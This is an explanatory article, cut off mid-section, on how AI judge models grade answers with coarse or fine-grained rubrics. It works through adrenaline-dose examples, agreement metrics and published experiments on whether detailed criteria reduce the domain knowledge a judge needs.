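# Coarse and fine-grained rubrics for AI judges, and the domain knowledge needed to apply them

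## What a judge model does with a rubric

A judge model is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. Researchers and developers use judge models to score answers to open-ended questions, such as a patient's question about a missed dose or a request to survey the research on some topic. The judge works from a rubric, a written set of one or more criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not met, or scores it on a scale. A coarse rubric has a few broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and applies to every question in a test. A fine-grained rubric has many narrow criteria, usually for one question.

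Coarse criteria can require more domain knowledge from the judge than fine-grained ones. A judge needs to know something about the blood thinner warfarin to decide whether an answer about it is "accurate", but mostly just needs to read the answer to decide whether it recommends a double dose after a missed one. Researchers have tried to determine by experiment whether narrow criteria remove the need for medical, legal or technical knowledge, and how wrong answers get through when they don't.

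Models do this work because the alternatives are poor. A short program can grade a multiple-choice test, but good medical advice can be worded in many ways, and an answer can be partly right. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls such tasks "non-verifiable", meaning that no exact programmatic check can decide success. Human experts can decide it, but they are slow and expensive. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) checked the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results for some 3,500 health questions against a total of 41,180 criteria that physicians had written for those questions. The team's own coders had no clinical expertise and could not have checked that many criteria by hand, so OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 did the grading. Keyword matching would not have worked either, because a summary could satisfy a criterion by paraphrase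 or implication.

### What the judge receives and returns

*Autorubric* is an open-source program for this kind of grading, and its defaults are fairly typical of common practice. It sends the judge a separate request for each criterion, containing the task, the answer and that one criterion, so three judges and twelve criteria require 36 requests per answer. The judge returns a verdict (met, unmet or cannot assess) and an explanation of one or two sentences that cites evidence. The user decides in advance whether the program skips a criterion marked "cannot assess", gives it zero or partial credit, or treats it as failed.

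Each quality gets a separate request because a judge that rates several at once tends to confuse them, so fluent writing can earn credit for accuracy. The judge's explanations let a person audit its verdicts, although Rao and Callison-Burch regard the explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations that can't replace human review.

Some evaluations also show the judge a reference answer, or answer key, that the evaluators believe to be correct. *Autorubric* supports this but leaves it off by default. A judge that has no reference answer and can't look things up can get facts only from the rubric and its training.

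### Holistic and analytic rubrics

Rubrics come from education, where they were in use long before anyone applied them to language models. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard distinction between analytic and holistic rubrics. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores the criteria one at a time, which gives the student useful feedback. A grader using a holistic rubric makes one overall judgment, which is faster but less informative.

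The distinction between analytic and holistic scoring differs slightly from the one between coarse and fine-grained rubrics. A judge that gives separate verdicts on accuracy, completeness and tone is using an analytic but coarse rubric. A judge given thirty narrow criteria and asked for a single mark out of ten is scoring holistically with a fine-grained rubric.

Aich and colleagues also treat a rubric as a measuring instrument and borrow two terms from measurement theory. Reliability is how reproducible the grades are, and validity is whether they measure what they are supposed to measure. A rubric can be reliable without being valid. For example, judges may agree perfectly on whether an answer mentions a drug when what matters is whether the drug is safe for the patient.

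Medical schools have argued for decades over a similar choice, between checklists and global ratings. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through timed stations and perform a task at each, such as taking a history or suturing a wound. Examiners score them with yes/no checklists or global rating scales. *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) classes checklists as analytic and global scales as holistic. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested both on 53 surgery residents at eight stations, with two qualified surgeons marking at each. Reliability across stations was 0.79 for checklists and 0.85 for global ratings alone, and the global ratings also tracked the residents' level of training better. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) objected that *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*.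 This is probably because experienced clinicians skip steps and lose checklist marks for it. The case against checklists has since softened. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) cites a review of 45 studies that found the evidence for checklists stronger than people had thought.

These studies bear on judge models because they differ in who did the rating. Regehr's global ratings came from surgeons. When the Medical Council of Canada had trouble recruiting physicians, it arranged for trained health care workers to score three history-taking stations alongside them. Humphrey-Murto, Smee and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of physician examiners and trained assessors*, found no significant overall difference between the two groups' scores, but pass/fail decisions would have misclassified between 14% and 25% of examinees. They concluded that trained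 assessors might replace physicians for checklists, but not for global ratings. Yudkowsky, Hyderi and colleagues (2019), in *Can Non-Clinician Raters Be Trained to Assess Clinical Reasoning*, put the faculty's knowledge into the instrument, using checklists with faculty-specified scoring formulas. Non-clinicians who used them to grade students' patient notes matched faculty ratings exactly 87% of the time in a pilot and 83% in the main study. Even so, three of the four students who failed on the notes passed once faculty had corrected the scores. Read and colleagues' study is a partial counterexample, since its novice raters were more reliable with the global scale (0.70) than with the checklist (0.42). But those raters were new to this kind of examination, not necessarily to veterinary work, and they always filled in the checklist first.

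### Levels of detail in HealthBench

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, is the most convenient example of how detailed a rubric can be, because it has criteria at several levels for the same material. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations with laypeople or health professionals, each with a physician-written rubric. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which used the test on a clinical assistant, reports that each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for content a good answer should contain and negative points for errors and harmful advice. Agnoli and colleagues quote one criterion that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. In the material they graded, the median question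 had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, sets out four levels of detail:

- **No rubric.** The judge reads the question and the answer and gives one score.
- **Fixed axes.** The judge applies the same five criteria to every answer: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following.
- **Shared criteria.** The judge applies criteria that suit a whole group of conversations. For emergencies, one such criterion is that the advice to seek emergency care comes early and clearly.
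- **Question-specific criteria.** The judge applies the criteria that physicians wrote for this one conversation, such as the warfarin criterion above.

Dhole counts 37 shared criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyse the portion of HealthBench in which physicians graded model answers, and count 34 "consensus criteria", a few of them with identical wording. Those 34 matter more than their number suggests, because every physician verdict in that portion is on one of them. The question-specific criteria are far more numerous, and are the ones that mention particular drugs, doses and warning signs. When Dhole compared the four levels, judges told good answers from bad ones best with question-specific criteria.

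### From verdicts to a score

The usual score for an answer is

score = (sum of the points of all met criteria) ÷ (sum of all the positive points)

with anything below 0 raised to 0. Penalties enter the top of the fraction but not the bottom, so an answer reaches 1 only if it meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty.

Ravichandran and colleagues give an example of how a rubric score is calculated. A clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia has a joint bleed that will not stop, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling despite factor replacement (an infusion of the missing clotting protein). The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation, and 8 for recommending factor replacement with specific dosing. It subtracts 10 if the answer fails to direct the user to emergency help. The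 assistant's answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids. It discussed dosing but gave no figure, so it earned nothing for that item, and it lost 10 points because it never told the clinician to call anyone. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, which is scored as 0.

"Met" counts against the answer on a penalty criterion, since it means that the answer did the harmful thing. The dosing criterion is incomplete because it requires a specific dose without giving the right one. The judge could mark it unmet here because the answer contained no figure. If the answer had given a dose ten times too high, only a judge with some knowledge of hemophilia treatment would have had grounds to object.

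How many points each criterion gets is a matter of judgment. Aich and colleagues examined 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks and found that 10 gave more weight to the less essential criteria, so an answer could fail on what mattered most and still score well. Their "expert panel" was a language model playing personas, so I would treat the 10 as a rough figure.

### Measuring whether the judge is right

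Researchers usually evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on the same answers. A false pass is a verdict of "met" on a criterion that the answer does not meet, or of "correct" on a wrong answer. A false fail is the reverse. Penalty criteria reverse the effect of these errors on the score. For example, a judge that overlooks a dangerous recommendation commits a false fail, and the answer scores higher than it should.

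The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of criteria on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert has checked 100 criteria and found 77 met and 23 not met, and two judges grade the same 100.

| | Lenient judge | Discerning judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert met, judge met | 76 | 60 |
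| Expert met, judge not met (false fail) | 1 | 17 |
| Expert not met, judge met (false pass) | 20 | 6 |
| Expert not met, judge not met | 3 | 17 |
| Raw agreement | 79% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The lenient judge has the higher raw agreement, but it marked 20 of the 23 failures as passes. The other three measures reflect these errors in different ways.

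Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. The lenient judge gives a verdict of "met" in 96% of cases and the expert in 77%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on "met" in 0.96 × 0.77 = 73.9% of cases and on "not met" in 0.04 × 0.23 = 0.9%, for a chance agreement of 74.8%. Their actual agreement is 79%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (79 − 74.8) ÷ (100 − 74.8), or about 0.17.

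Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. An F1 score combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). On "not met", the lenient judge has a precision of 3 out of 4 and a recall of 3 out of 23, for an F1 of 0.22. On "met", its F1 is 0.88. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures that the judge flags (3 of 23) and the share of met criteria that it marks as met (76 of 77). A judge that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average.

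The 77% in the example comes from Borgohain and Mariathas, who report that 77.0% of the 60,896 individual physician verdicts in their HealthBench data were "met". A program that always printed "met" would therefore agree with about 77% of them, with a kappa of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Penalty criteria can have the opposite imbalance, with most verdicts "not met". Agnoli and colleagues found harmful content in 22.2% of the Google summaries whose rubrics anticipated a specific harmful claim. A judge that never detected such a claim would have been right about the other 78%.

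Kappa depends on how lopsided the verdicts are, so kappas from tests with different mixes of verdicts are hard to compare. If the discerning judge kept the same error rates but the expert found 95% of criteria met, its kappa would drop from 0.44 to about 0.18, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.76. Pairs of graders with the same raw agreement can also have very different kappas. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models grade reports by AI research assistants, the judges agreed on 78.5% of criteria, almost the same as the lenient judge and the expert above, but their kappa was 0.53 because their verdicts were more evenly split.

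For scores on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the judges. If nearly all the variation comes from the answers, the ICC is close to 1 and it hardly matters which judge grades them. Borgohain and Mariathas used the same method to break down the variation in the physicians' met/not-met verdicts. They found that 2.4% came from some physicians being stricter than others and 15.8% from some criteria being harder to meet. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, how a particular physician read it, and chance.

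## What each kind of criterion asks the judge to know

The hemophilia rubric above offered 8 points for recommending factor replacement with a specific dose. That criterion is narrow, since it covers a single item of the treatment, but it doesn't state the right dose, so the judge has to work it out. How much of an answer a criterion covers is separate from whether it states the expected content. The two are easy to confuse, probably because so many of the narrow criteria that experts write also state the expected content.

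A self-contained criterion states the expected fact or value, so the judge can compare the answer with it. An ungrounded criterion asks whether something is correct without saying what the correct content is. Aich and colleagues list "ungrounded verification" among nine ways in which a rubric can fail. Their example is a task to compute the totals of 30 invoices, whose entire rubric is "Totals are correct". The wording is clear and covers only one thing, but a grader still has to add up 30 invoices. The fault is also easy to overlook. When the team removed expected values from criteria in 60 rubrics, a model asked to name the problem never got it right.

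### Four criteria for one dose

Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that can block the airway or make blood pressure collapse. The main treatment is an injection of adrenaline (epinephrine in the United States). Resuscitation Council UK's *Guidance* on the condition recommends 500 micrograms (0.5 mg) for teenagers and adults. A treatment chart from the council specifies an injection into a muscle, with another after five minutes if the patient is no better. The latest version of the council's *Emergency treatment of anaphylactic reactions*, from January 2026, did not change the clinical advice.

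Suppose a user asks how much adrenaline an adult in anaphylaxis needs, and a model recommends injecting 0.05 mg into the muscle, a tenth of the right dose. The wording of the criterion determines whether the answer loses points for this error.

| Criterion | Narrow? | States the fact? | The judge's task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The answer is accurate" | No | No | Pick out the claims, recall the facts about each, and weigh any errors |
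| "Gives the correct dose" | Yes | No | Find the dose and recall what it should be |
| "States 0.5 mg intramuscularly" | Yes | Yes | Find the dose and route and compare them with the criterion |
| "Agrees with this summary: 0.5 mg into a muscle, repeated after five minutes if no better" | Less so | Yes | Compare several statements with the summary |

A judge applying "the answer is accurate" may miss a wrong dose because it overlooks the number, doesn't recall the correct one, or notices the error but decides that the answer is accurate on the whole. "Gives the correct dose" directs the judge to the number, so the main remaining risk is that it doesn't recall the correct dose. With "States 0.5 mg intramuscularly", the judge only has to compare the answer with the criterion, so it could apply the criterion correctly to a drug it had never come across.

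The adult adrenaline dose is one of the best-known numbers in emergency medicine, so a current model will almost certainly get it right. The difference between the two narrow criteria matters more for rarer drugs, recent changes to guidelines, and the law of small jurisdictions. A fairly broad criterion can also state the facts, as the last row of the table shows, and a reference answer supplies them in much the same way.

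### What matching still requires

Applying even a self-contained criterion takes some knowledge, because answers rarely repeat its exact words. Doctors often give a dose of adrenaline as a volume of solution, with the strength as a ratio. A 1:1,000 solution has 1 gram of adrenaline in 1,000 ml, or 1 mg per ml. The chart from Resuscitation Council UK gives the adult dose as 0.5 ml of 1:1,000, which is 0.5 mg. Doctors also use a weaker 1:10,000 solution. An emergency sheet from LWH Anaesthetics describes diluting it tenfold to get 1:100,000, which the sheet equates with 5 mg in 500 ml. The 1:10,000 solution therefore contains 0.1 mg per ml, and 0.5 ml of it contains 0.05 mg.

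| Wording in the answer | Adrenaline | Meets "states 0.5 mg intramuscularly"? | Knowledge needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 micrograms IM | 0.5 mg | Yes | The units and the abbreviation |
| 0.5 ml of 1:1,000 into the thigh muscle | 0.5 mg | Yes | 1:1,000 is 1 mg/ml |
| 0.5 ml of 1:10,000 into the thigh muscle | 0.05 mg | No | 1:10,000 is 0.1 mg/ml |
| 0.5 mg into a vein | 0.5 mg | No | None beyond the criterion |

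The two middle rows differ by a single zero, and both contain "0.5" but not "mg". A judge that can't convert the ratios has no reason to grade them differently, so it will either pass both, including a tenfold underdose, or fail both, including a correct answer.

Some judges' instructions, read literally, forbid them to convert units. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that tells the judge to follow the criterion strictly and not to consider its own opinions or "external knowledge". A model probably converts units anyway, but the instruction makes sense only if the criterion already contains everything the judge needs, including the equivalent values in other units.

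The rubric's writer can put the conversion into the criterion: "States 0.5 mg (500 micrograms) intramuscularly. 0.5 ml of 1:1,000 counts, and 0.5 ml of 1:10,000 does not." The judge can then grade those two wordings without knowing any pharmacology, but it still needs some for wordings the writer didn't think of, such as 0.01 mg per kilogram of body weight up to a maximum of 0.5 mg, which is the same dose for an adult of 50 kg or more.

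### Acceptable alternatives

An answer can also depart from the criterion and still be right. Resuscitation Council UK notes that most auto-injectors prescribed for adults deliver 300 micrograms (0.3 mg), not the recommended 500. A model that rightly tells someone having a reaction at home to use an auto-injector that is within reach, and mentions that it contains 0.3 mg, fails "states 0.5 mg intramuscularly". The right dose also depends on the patient. Primary Care Notebook's *Adrenaline in adults with anaphylaxis* gives 500 micrograms for patients over 12, but 300 for children in that group who are small or prepubertal.

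Aich and colleagues call a criterion "rigid" if it demands something stricter or narrower than the task does. A judge that knows about anaphylaxis can recognize that the auto-injector advice is sound, but it has to fail the answer if it follows the rubric. A judge that knows nothing about anaphylaxis would return the same verdict. More knowledge helps with rigid criteria only if the judge is allowed to override them, and that permission would also let it override correct criteria.

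A criterion can list every acceptable answer when there are only a few. One of the model criteria in Shen and colleagues' guidelines names all three winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics and accepts any of them. Acceptable treatments can seldom be listed so completely, so rubric writers often use a looser word. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full correction as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, the usual unit), but recommends giving only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric therefore awards 5 points for recommending "about 150 mEq". A judge can grade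 an answer of 150 or 780 just by reading the criterion, but it has to know something about acidosis to decide whether 100 or 250 is close enough.

### The rule that criteria be self-contained

Several teams have made self-containment a rule for anyone, human or model, who writes criteria. Their wordings differ in how much they promise.

The guidelines that Shen and colleagues reproduce mark "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as bad and give a version that says the capital "is Ottawa" instead. They also require that a judge be able to verify each criterion without an external search. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a test of 820 reasoning problems, 528 of which have rubrics. The rubric writers had to put the specific value into the criterion, as in "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters", so that a judge could apply it without the reference answer. For *PRBench*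 (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, under the rule that "all info needed to score a response must be included in the criterion". Gunjal and colleagues go furthest, saying that a human or a model should be able to assess each item "without requiring external context or domain-specific knowledge".

The *GIM* version is the easiest to satisfy, since anyone can see whether a criterion contains a value. Hardly any technical criterion fully meets the version in *Rubrics as Rewards*, as the example of the two strengths of adrenaline shows.

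When writers follow the rule, a judge can grade work that it could not do itself. One *GIM* problem shows a picture of a maze and asks which turns a character must make to reach a green circle. Four leading models averaged 0.34 on it, often because they lost track of which way the character was facing. A judge can check its criteria, such as "Identifies the first decision as TURN RIGHT", without seeing the maze. Another problem asks where and when a meeting took place, according to a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, and ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery. Models averaged 0.48 on this problem, mostly because they accepted the letter as genuine. A judge might well have made the same mistake without the criterion "Notes that ZIP codes did not exist in 1955".

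The rule makes the criterion's writer supply the domain knowledge once per question, instead of the judge supplying it once per answer. Patel and colleagues estimate that each problem took about 11 hours of human work, including writing and reviewing the question. But a second expert can then check the facts before grading starts. In *PRBench*, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed.

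### Where the rule falls short

A self-contained criterion can be wrong. One of the science questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, which is not a word and is presumably a mistake for "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence about boric acid and doesn't mention them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the rubric from the question and reference answer, and it assigned 4 of the 24 positive points to explaining, with an example, how immulcifiers could modify solubility. An answer can earn those points by inventing properties for immulcifiers and may lose them by objecting to the word. A judge that knew chemistry would have grounds to doubt the criterion, but criteria are required to be self-contained so that the judge doesn't need such knowledge.

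Facts also go out of date. The *GIM* guidelines therefore call for timeless wording, such as "the 47th US president" instead of "the current president". A drug dose has no equally simple timeless wording. The British anaphylaxis guideline is due for review in January 2029, and the criterion "states 0.5 mg intramuscularly" will become wrong if the reviewers change the dose.

Writers don't always follow the rule, and some work under instructions that conflict with it. The prompt from Shen and colleagues that gives the Ottawa example also says that a new criterion must not answer the question directly. For the question "What is the capital of Canada?", no criterion can follow both the example and that instruction. A legal example in their paper shows the effect. A student falsely accuses his former roommate of theft, and the roommate sues him for malicious prosecution. The question, which has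 ten answer options, is whether the court may hear evidence that the student has a reputation for dishonesty. A model wrote six criteria, then split any that too many sample answers met, which produced ten criteria.

Some of the new criteria are both narrower and better grounded. "Correctly considers the legal elements required to prove malicious prosecution" became a criterion that lists the elements: criminal proceedings, an ending in the accused's favor, no probable cause, and malice. Others are only narrower. One requires that the answer "clearly distinguishes between the legal concept of reputation and character" but doesn't give the distinction, so the judge has to know it. None of the ten criteria includes the correct option, so an answer could discuss all the right doctrines, choose the wrong letter, and still get full marks. The model didn't follow the ban on giving the answer consistently,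 though. For a trick question about how many apples are left, its first criterion includes the answer, 10.

A criterion can also depend on the question. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes and refines rubrics. Its judge sees the answer and one criterion but not the question, on the assumption that the criterion is self-contained. One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires the answer to use the patient's weight of 65 kg and his "critical pH, PCO2, and HCO3 values". It states the weight, but the other values are only in the question, so a judge like *Rubricon*'s couldn't tell whether the answer had copied them correctly.

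Finally, some qualities don't reduce to a value. In one *GIM* problem, a doctoral student in polymer chemistry wants to explain a problem with an experiment to a friend. The friend turned down a similar place to become a coal miner and already knows the subject, so one criterion is that the answer avoids "scientific basics or unnecessary detail". To apply it, the judge has to know what counts as basic in polymer chemistry.

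### Claims that no criterion mentions

A rubric of self-contained criteria checks only the content that its writer thought of. For example, Numark's *Appropriate dose*, a page of training material from a British pharmacy group, correctly gives the adult dose of adrenaline as 500 micrograms, injected into the thigh as 0.5 ml of a 1 in 1,000 solution. But it also describes that solution as "1mcg/ml", when the right figure is 1 mg/ml, a thousand times more. If 1 mcg/ml were right, a patient would need half a liter. The page fully meets the criterion "states 0.5 mg intramuscularly" and loses no marks for the false statement.

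In this case, a careful reader could find the mistake by arithmetic because the numbers on the page are inconsistent. Most false claims are harder to spot. A model might give the right dose but advise waiting an hour before a second one instead of the five minutes in the guideline. That answer is internally consistent. If the rubric has no criterion about the second dose, even a judge that has knowledge of the guideline has nowhere to record the error.

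Rubric guidelines ask for complete coverage, but mainly of the good answer. Akyürek and colleagues want the criteria to cover all aspects of a perfect response, and Patel and colleagues want them to be complete enough for someone to reconstruct the ideal answer from the rubric. Rubric writers can meet these standards, but they can't also list every false claim a bad answer might add.

Only an open criterion covers every claim a response might make. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed rubric of this kind, and it trained models less well than question-specific rubrics did. One of its items requires that the response "contains correct information without factual errors". Such a criterion has to be ungrounded, because its writer can't supply the correct version of a claim that no one has made yet. Aich and colleagues recommend that broad demands for verification at least specify which claims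 to check, which sources to use, what to do if the sources conflict, and how many errors to allow. If the judge has the council's chart, "Every dose and interval agrees with the council's chart" is much easier to apply than "contains no incorrect claims", but it doesn't cover a false claim about, say, antihistamines.

Another approach is to predict likely errors and write a penalty for each, which can be self-contained. One criterion in *PRBench* deducts points if the response discusses Section 355 of the US tax code, which the expert who wrote the criterion had decided was irrelevant to the case. The judge can therefore apply the penalty without knowing tax law. But Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the penalties their models wrote were too generic to be of much use, because predicting the most common or serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise in the field.

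*Rubricon* automates the guessing with a step called negative probing. A model writes bad answers that the current rubric might fail to catch. A second model call, which is given the question and one bad answer but not the rubric, lists concrete defects. A third turns any relevant defect that the rubric doesn't cover into a new criterion. In the first round of refinement, this step increased the average rubric from 24.6 to 28.3 criteria. It should find errors that a model can invent and recognize. If the model listing defects would itself put the second dose after an hour, it won't list that timing as a defect, and the rubric won't cover it. The judge needs less knowledge only because the model listing defects has to supply it when the rubric is written.

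### How much a missed error changes the score

The effect of the judge's knowledge on the final score is easy to calculate. Take two answers that are identical except that one meets a certain criterion and the other doesn't. The criterion is worth w points, and all the positive points in the rubric add up to W. Let h be the probability that the judge marks the criterion met when it is met, and f the probability that it marks it met when it isn't, which is the rate of false passes. If both answers can expect S points from the other criteria, their expected scores are

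(S + wh) ÷ W and (S + wf) ÷ W

and the expected gap between them is

w(h − f) ÷ W

as long as neither score falls below zero, where the usual formula would cut it off.

Suppose the adrenaline criterion is worth 8 points out of 40. A perfect judge has h = 1 and f = 0, and separates the two answers by 20% of the maximum score. If a judge with h = 0.95 passes wrong doses 10% of the time, the gap is 8 × 0.85 ÷ 40, or 17%. If it passes them 80% of the time, the gap is 8 × 0.15 ÷ 40, or 3%. Leniency that raises h and f equally doesn't change the gap, since only the difference between them counts. A judge that marks everything as met has h = 1 and f = 1, so its gap is zero.

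The chance of ranking the two answers correctly on this criterion also falls, assuming that the judge's errors on the two answers are independent:

| | f = 0.10 | f = 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gap | 17% | 3% |
| Only the right answer gets the points | 85.5% | 19% |
| Both or neither get the points | 14% | 77% |
| Only the wrong answer gets the points | 0.5% | 4% |

Errors on the other criteria can hide a gap of 3%. Suppose the remaining 32 points come from 16 criteria worth 2 points each, both answers meet all of them, and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. These errors alone give the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of about 6%. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise but does not restore the 17%.

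The same formula applies to a penalty criterion, where w is the size of the penalty and h is the rate at which the judge catches the harmful content. A judge that lacks the domain knowledge then has a low h instead of a high f.

The rates h and f also affect the "strong–weak edge", which *Rubricon* uses to choose criteria. This is the share of a stronger model's answers that pass a criterion minus the share of a weaker model's. If the stronger model truly meets the criterion in a share p of its answers and the weaker model in a share q, and the judge's error rates are the same for both, the edge is (p − q)(h − f). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the edge is about 0.43 for the judge with f = 0.10 and 0.08 for the judge with f = 0.80. So a small edge can mean that the two models are about equally good on the criterion or that the judge can't apply it reliably, and the pass rates alone don't show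 which. Tkachenko and colleagues remove criteria with an edge below −0.10. This cutoff removes criteria that favor the weaker model but would keep one that the judge applies no better than chance.

### Easy criteria and broad ones

Adding criteria makes W larger, which shrinks the gap even if the judge doesn't change. If a writer adds twenty 2-point criteria to the adrenaline rubric, each for something almost any answer would mention, W goes from 40 to 80 and the gap falls from 17% to 8.5%. Aich and colleagues made a similar calculation for 60 human-written rubrics, finding how much of the score an answer would keep if it failed only the core criterion with the least weight. The average was 95%, but this figure is also rough because the core criteria came from the same simulated panel as before.

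Splitting criteria can have the same effect by accident. In another example from Shen and colleagues, a user wants a sales email that is as short as possible. The first rubric has seven criteria, including a 100-word limit, and the refined rubric has 30. If all criteria carry equal weight, an answer that fails on brevity loses 14% of the score under the first rubric and about 3% under the second. The refined rubric also drops the word limit, and the nearest replacement is "concise and efficient use of language". Most of the other new criteria reward additions such as case studies, statistics, a metaphor, or a list of technical methods, so an answer could score very well while ignoring the user's main request.

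Weights can offset some of this. Akyürek and colleagues reserve 8 to 10 points for criteria an answer must meet to address the question. But their legal rubrics have a median of 17 criteria, and if the other sixteen average 5 points each, a 10-point criterion is only 11% of the total.

One broad criterion can avoid dilution, since the rubric's writer can give it as much weight as they like, but the judge has to find an error before it can decide whether it is one. Suppose the criterion is "contains no incorrect claims" and an answer makes 20 claims, including the dose. The judge examines the dose closely 60% of the time, and in those cases it recalls the right figure 70% of the time, so it catches a wrong dose in 42% of cases. It also objects by mistake to 2% of true claims. An answer with no errors then passes only 67% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times), and an answer with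 the wrong dose passes about 40% of the time. If the criterion is worth 8 of the rubric's 40 points, the expected gap between the two answers is about 5% of the total score.

With the criterion "Gives the correct dose", the judge no longer has to search, but it still has to recall the right dose. If it passes a wrong dose whenever it can't recall the right one, f is 0.30, and the gap is 13% with h at 0.95. With "States 0.5 mg intramuscularly", the judge doesn't have to recall the dose either, and the gap rises to the 17% calculated above. The next table compares these figures with those for a less familiar drug, whose right dose the judge recalls only 20% of the time. For that drug, the last criterion would state that drug's dose instead. The rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values.

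| Criterion | Gap, familiar drug | Gap, unfamiliar drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Contains no incorrect claims" | 5% | 1% |
| "Gives the correct dose" | 13% | 3% |
| States the dose and route | 17% | 17% |

Narrowing the criterion produces most of the improvement for the familiar drug. For the unfamiliar one, it recovers only 2 percentage points, and stating the dose recovers another 14.

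## Experiments that change the rubric

That table uses made-up detection rates, but several teams have run similar comparisons with real judges. They had the same judges grade the same answers with different rubrics, varying either how detailed the criteria were or who wrote them.

### Four levels of detail

Dhole tested the four levels of detail in HealthBench (no rubric, five fixed axes, 37 shared criteria, and question-specific criteria) with judges of several sizes from Alibaba's Qwen family. The judge scored a good and a bad answer to each question separately, and Dhole counted how often the good answer scored higher.

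Question-specific criteria consistently gave the highest accuracy, and the shared criteria also did better than no rubric. Judges tended to mark the coarser criteria as met for both answers, which produced many ties.

The way Dhole produced the bad answers makes it doubtful that the judges lacked the medical knowledge to apply the coarse criteria. The good answers came from physicians. For the bad ones, Dhole gave a Qwen model the question and rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, and told it to write an answer that fit those rubrics. A reply to someone in labor might therefore follow criteria for a sprained ankle. Such an answer is off topic but not necessarily false, and a judge can reject it without knowing any obstetrics if the criteria mention labor.

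Some of the ties may be correct, because an off-target answer meets an accuracy criterion if every statement in it is true. It should still fail on completeness and on following instructions. A judge that passes it on all five axes is therefore too lenient, but not because it lacks medical knowledge.

A long and demanding rubric also produces fewer ties, even when the verdicts are random. Five met/not-met verdicts with equal points allow only six scores. If two answers each have a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently, they tie 46% of the time. With twelve criteria and a 50% chance, they tie 16% of the time, or less if the criteria carry different points.

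The form of the verdict matters for the same reason. *ExecRubrics* (2026) compares how accurately judges chose the better of two arguments using met/not-met verdicts and using scores from 1 to 10. Qwen3-14B tied 17 pairs and was 65% accurate with met/not-met verdicts, but tied only one pair and was 90% accurate with scores. Llama 3.1 8B also went from 17 ties to one, but its accuracy rose only from 67% to 71%, so it scored the worse argument higher in many of the pairs it had previously tied.

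Dhole's experiment is good evidence that question-specific criteria help a judge notice when an answer doesn't address the question. An experiment testing whether they also help it notice a wrong dose would need bad answers that are on topic and almost right.

### Answers that differ in one fact

Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers to HealthBench questions. The two answers in each pair differed only in one critical clinical fact. GPT-4.1 judged each pair six times, three in each order, and the majority verdict was used. It judged with no rubric, with a generic rubric of six criteria such as "clinical correctness" and "guideline adherence", or with one of two question-specific rubrics. GPT-4o wrote one from the question alone, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the other after searching medical websites.

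| Rubric | Right answer ahead | Tie | Wrong answer ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Generic | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% |
| Question-specific, from the question alone | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Question-specific, from retrieved sources | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |

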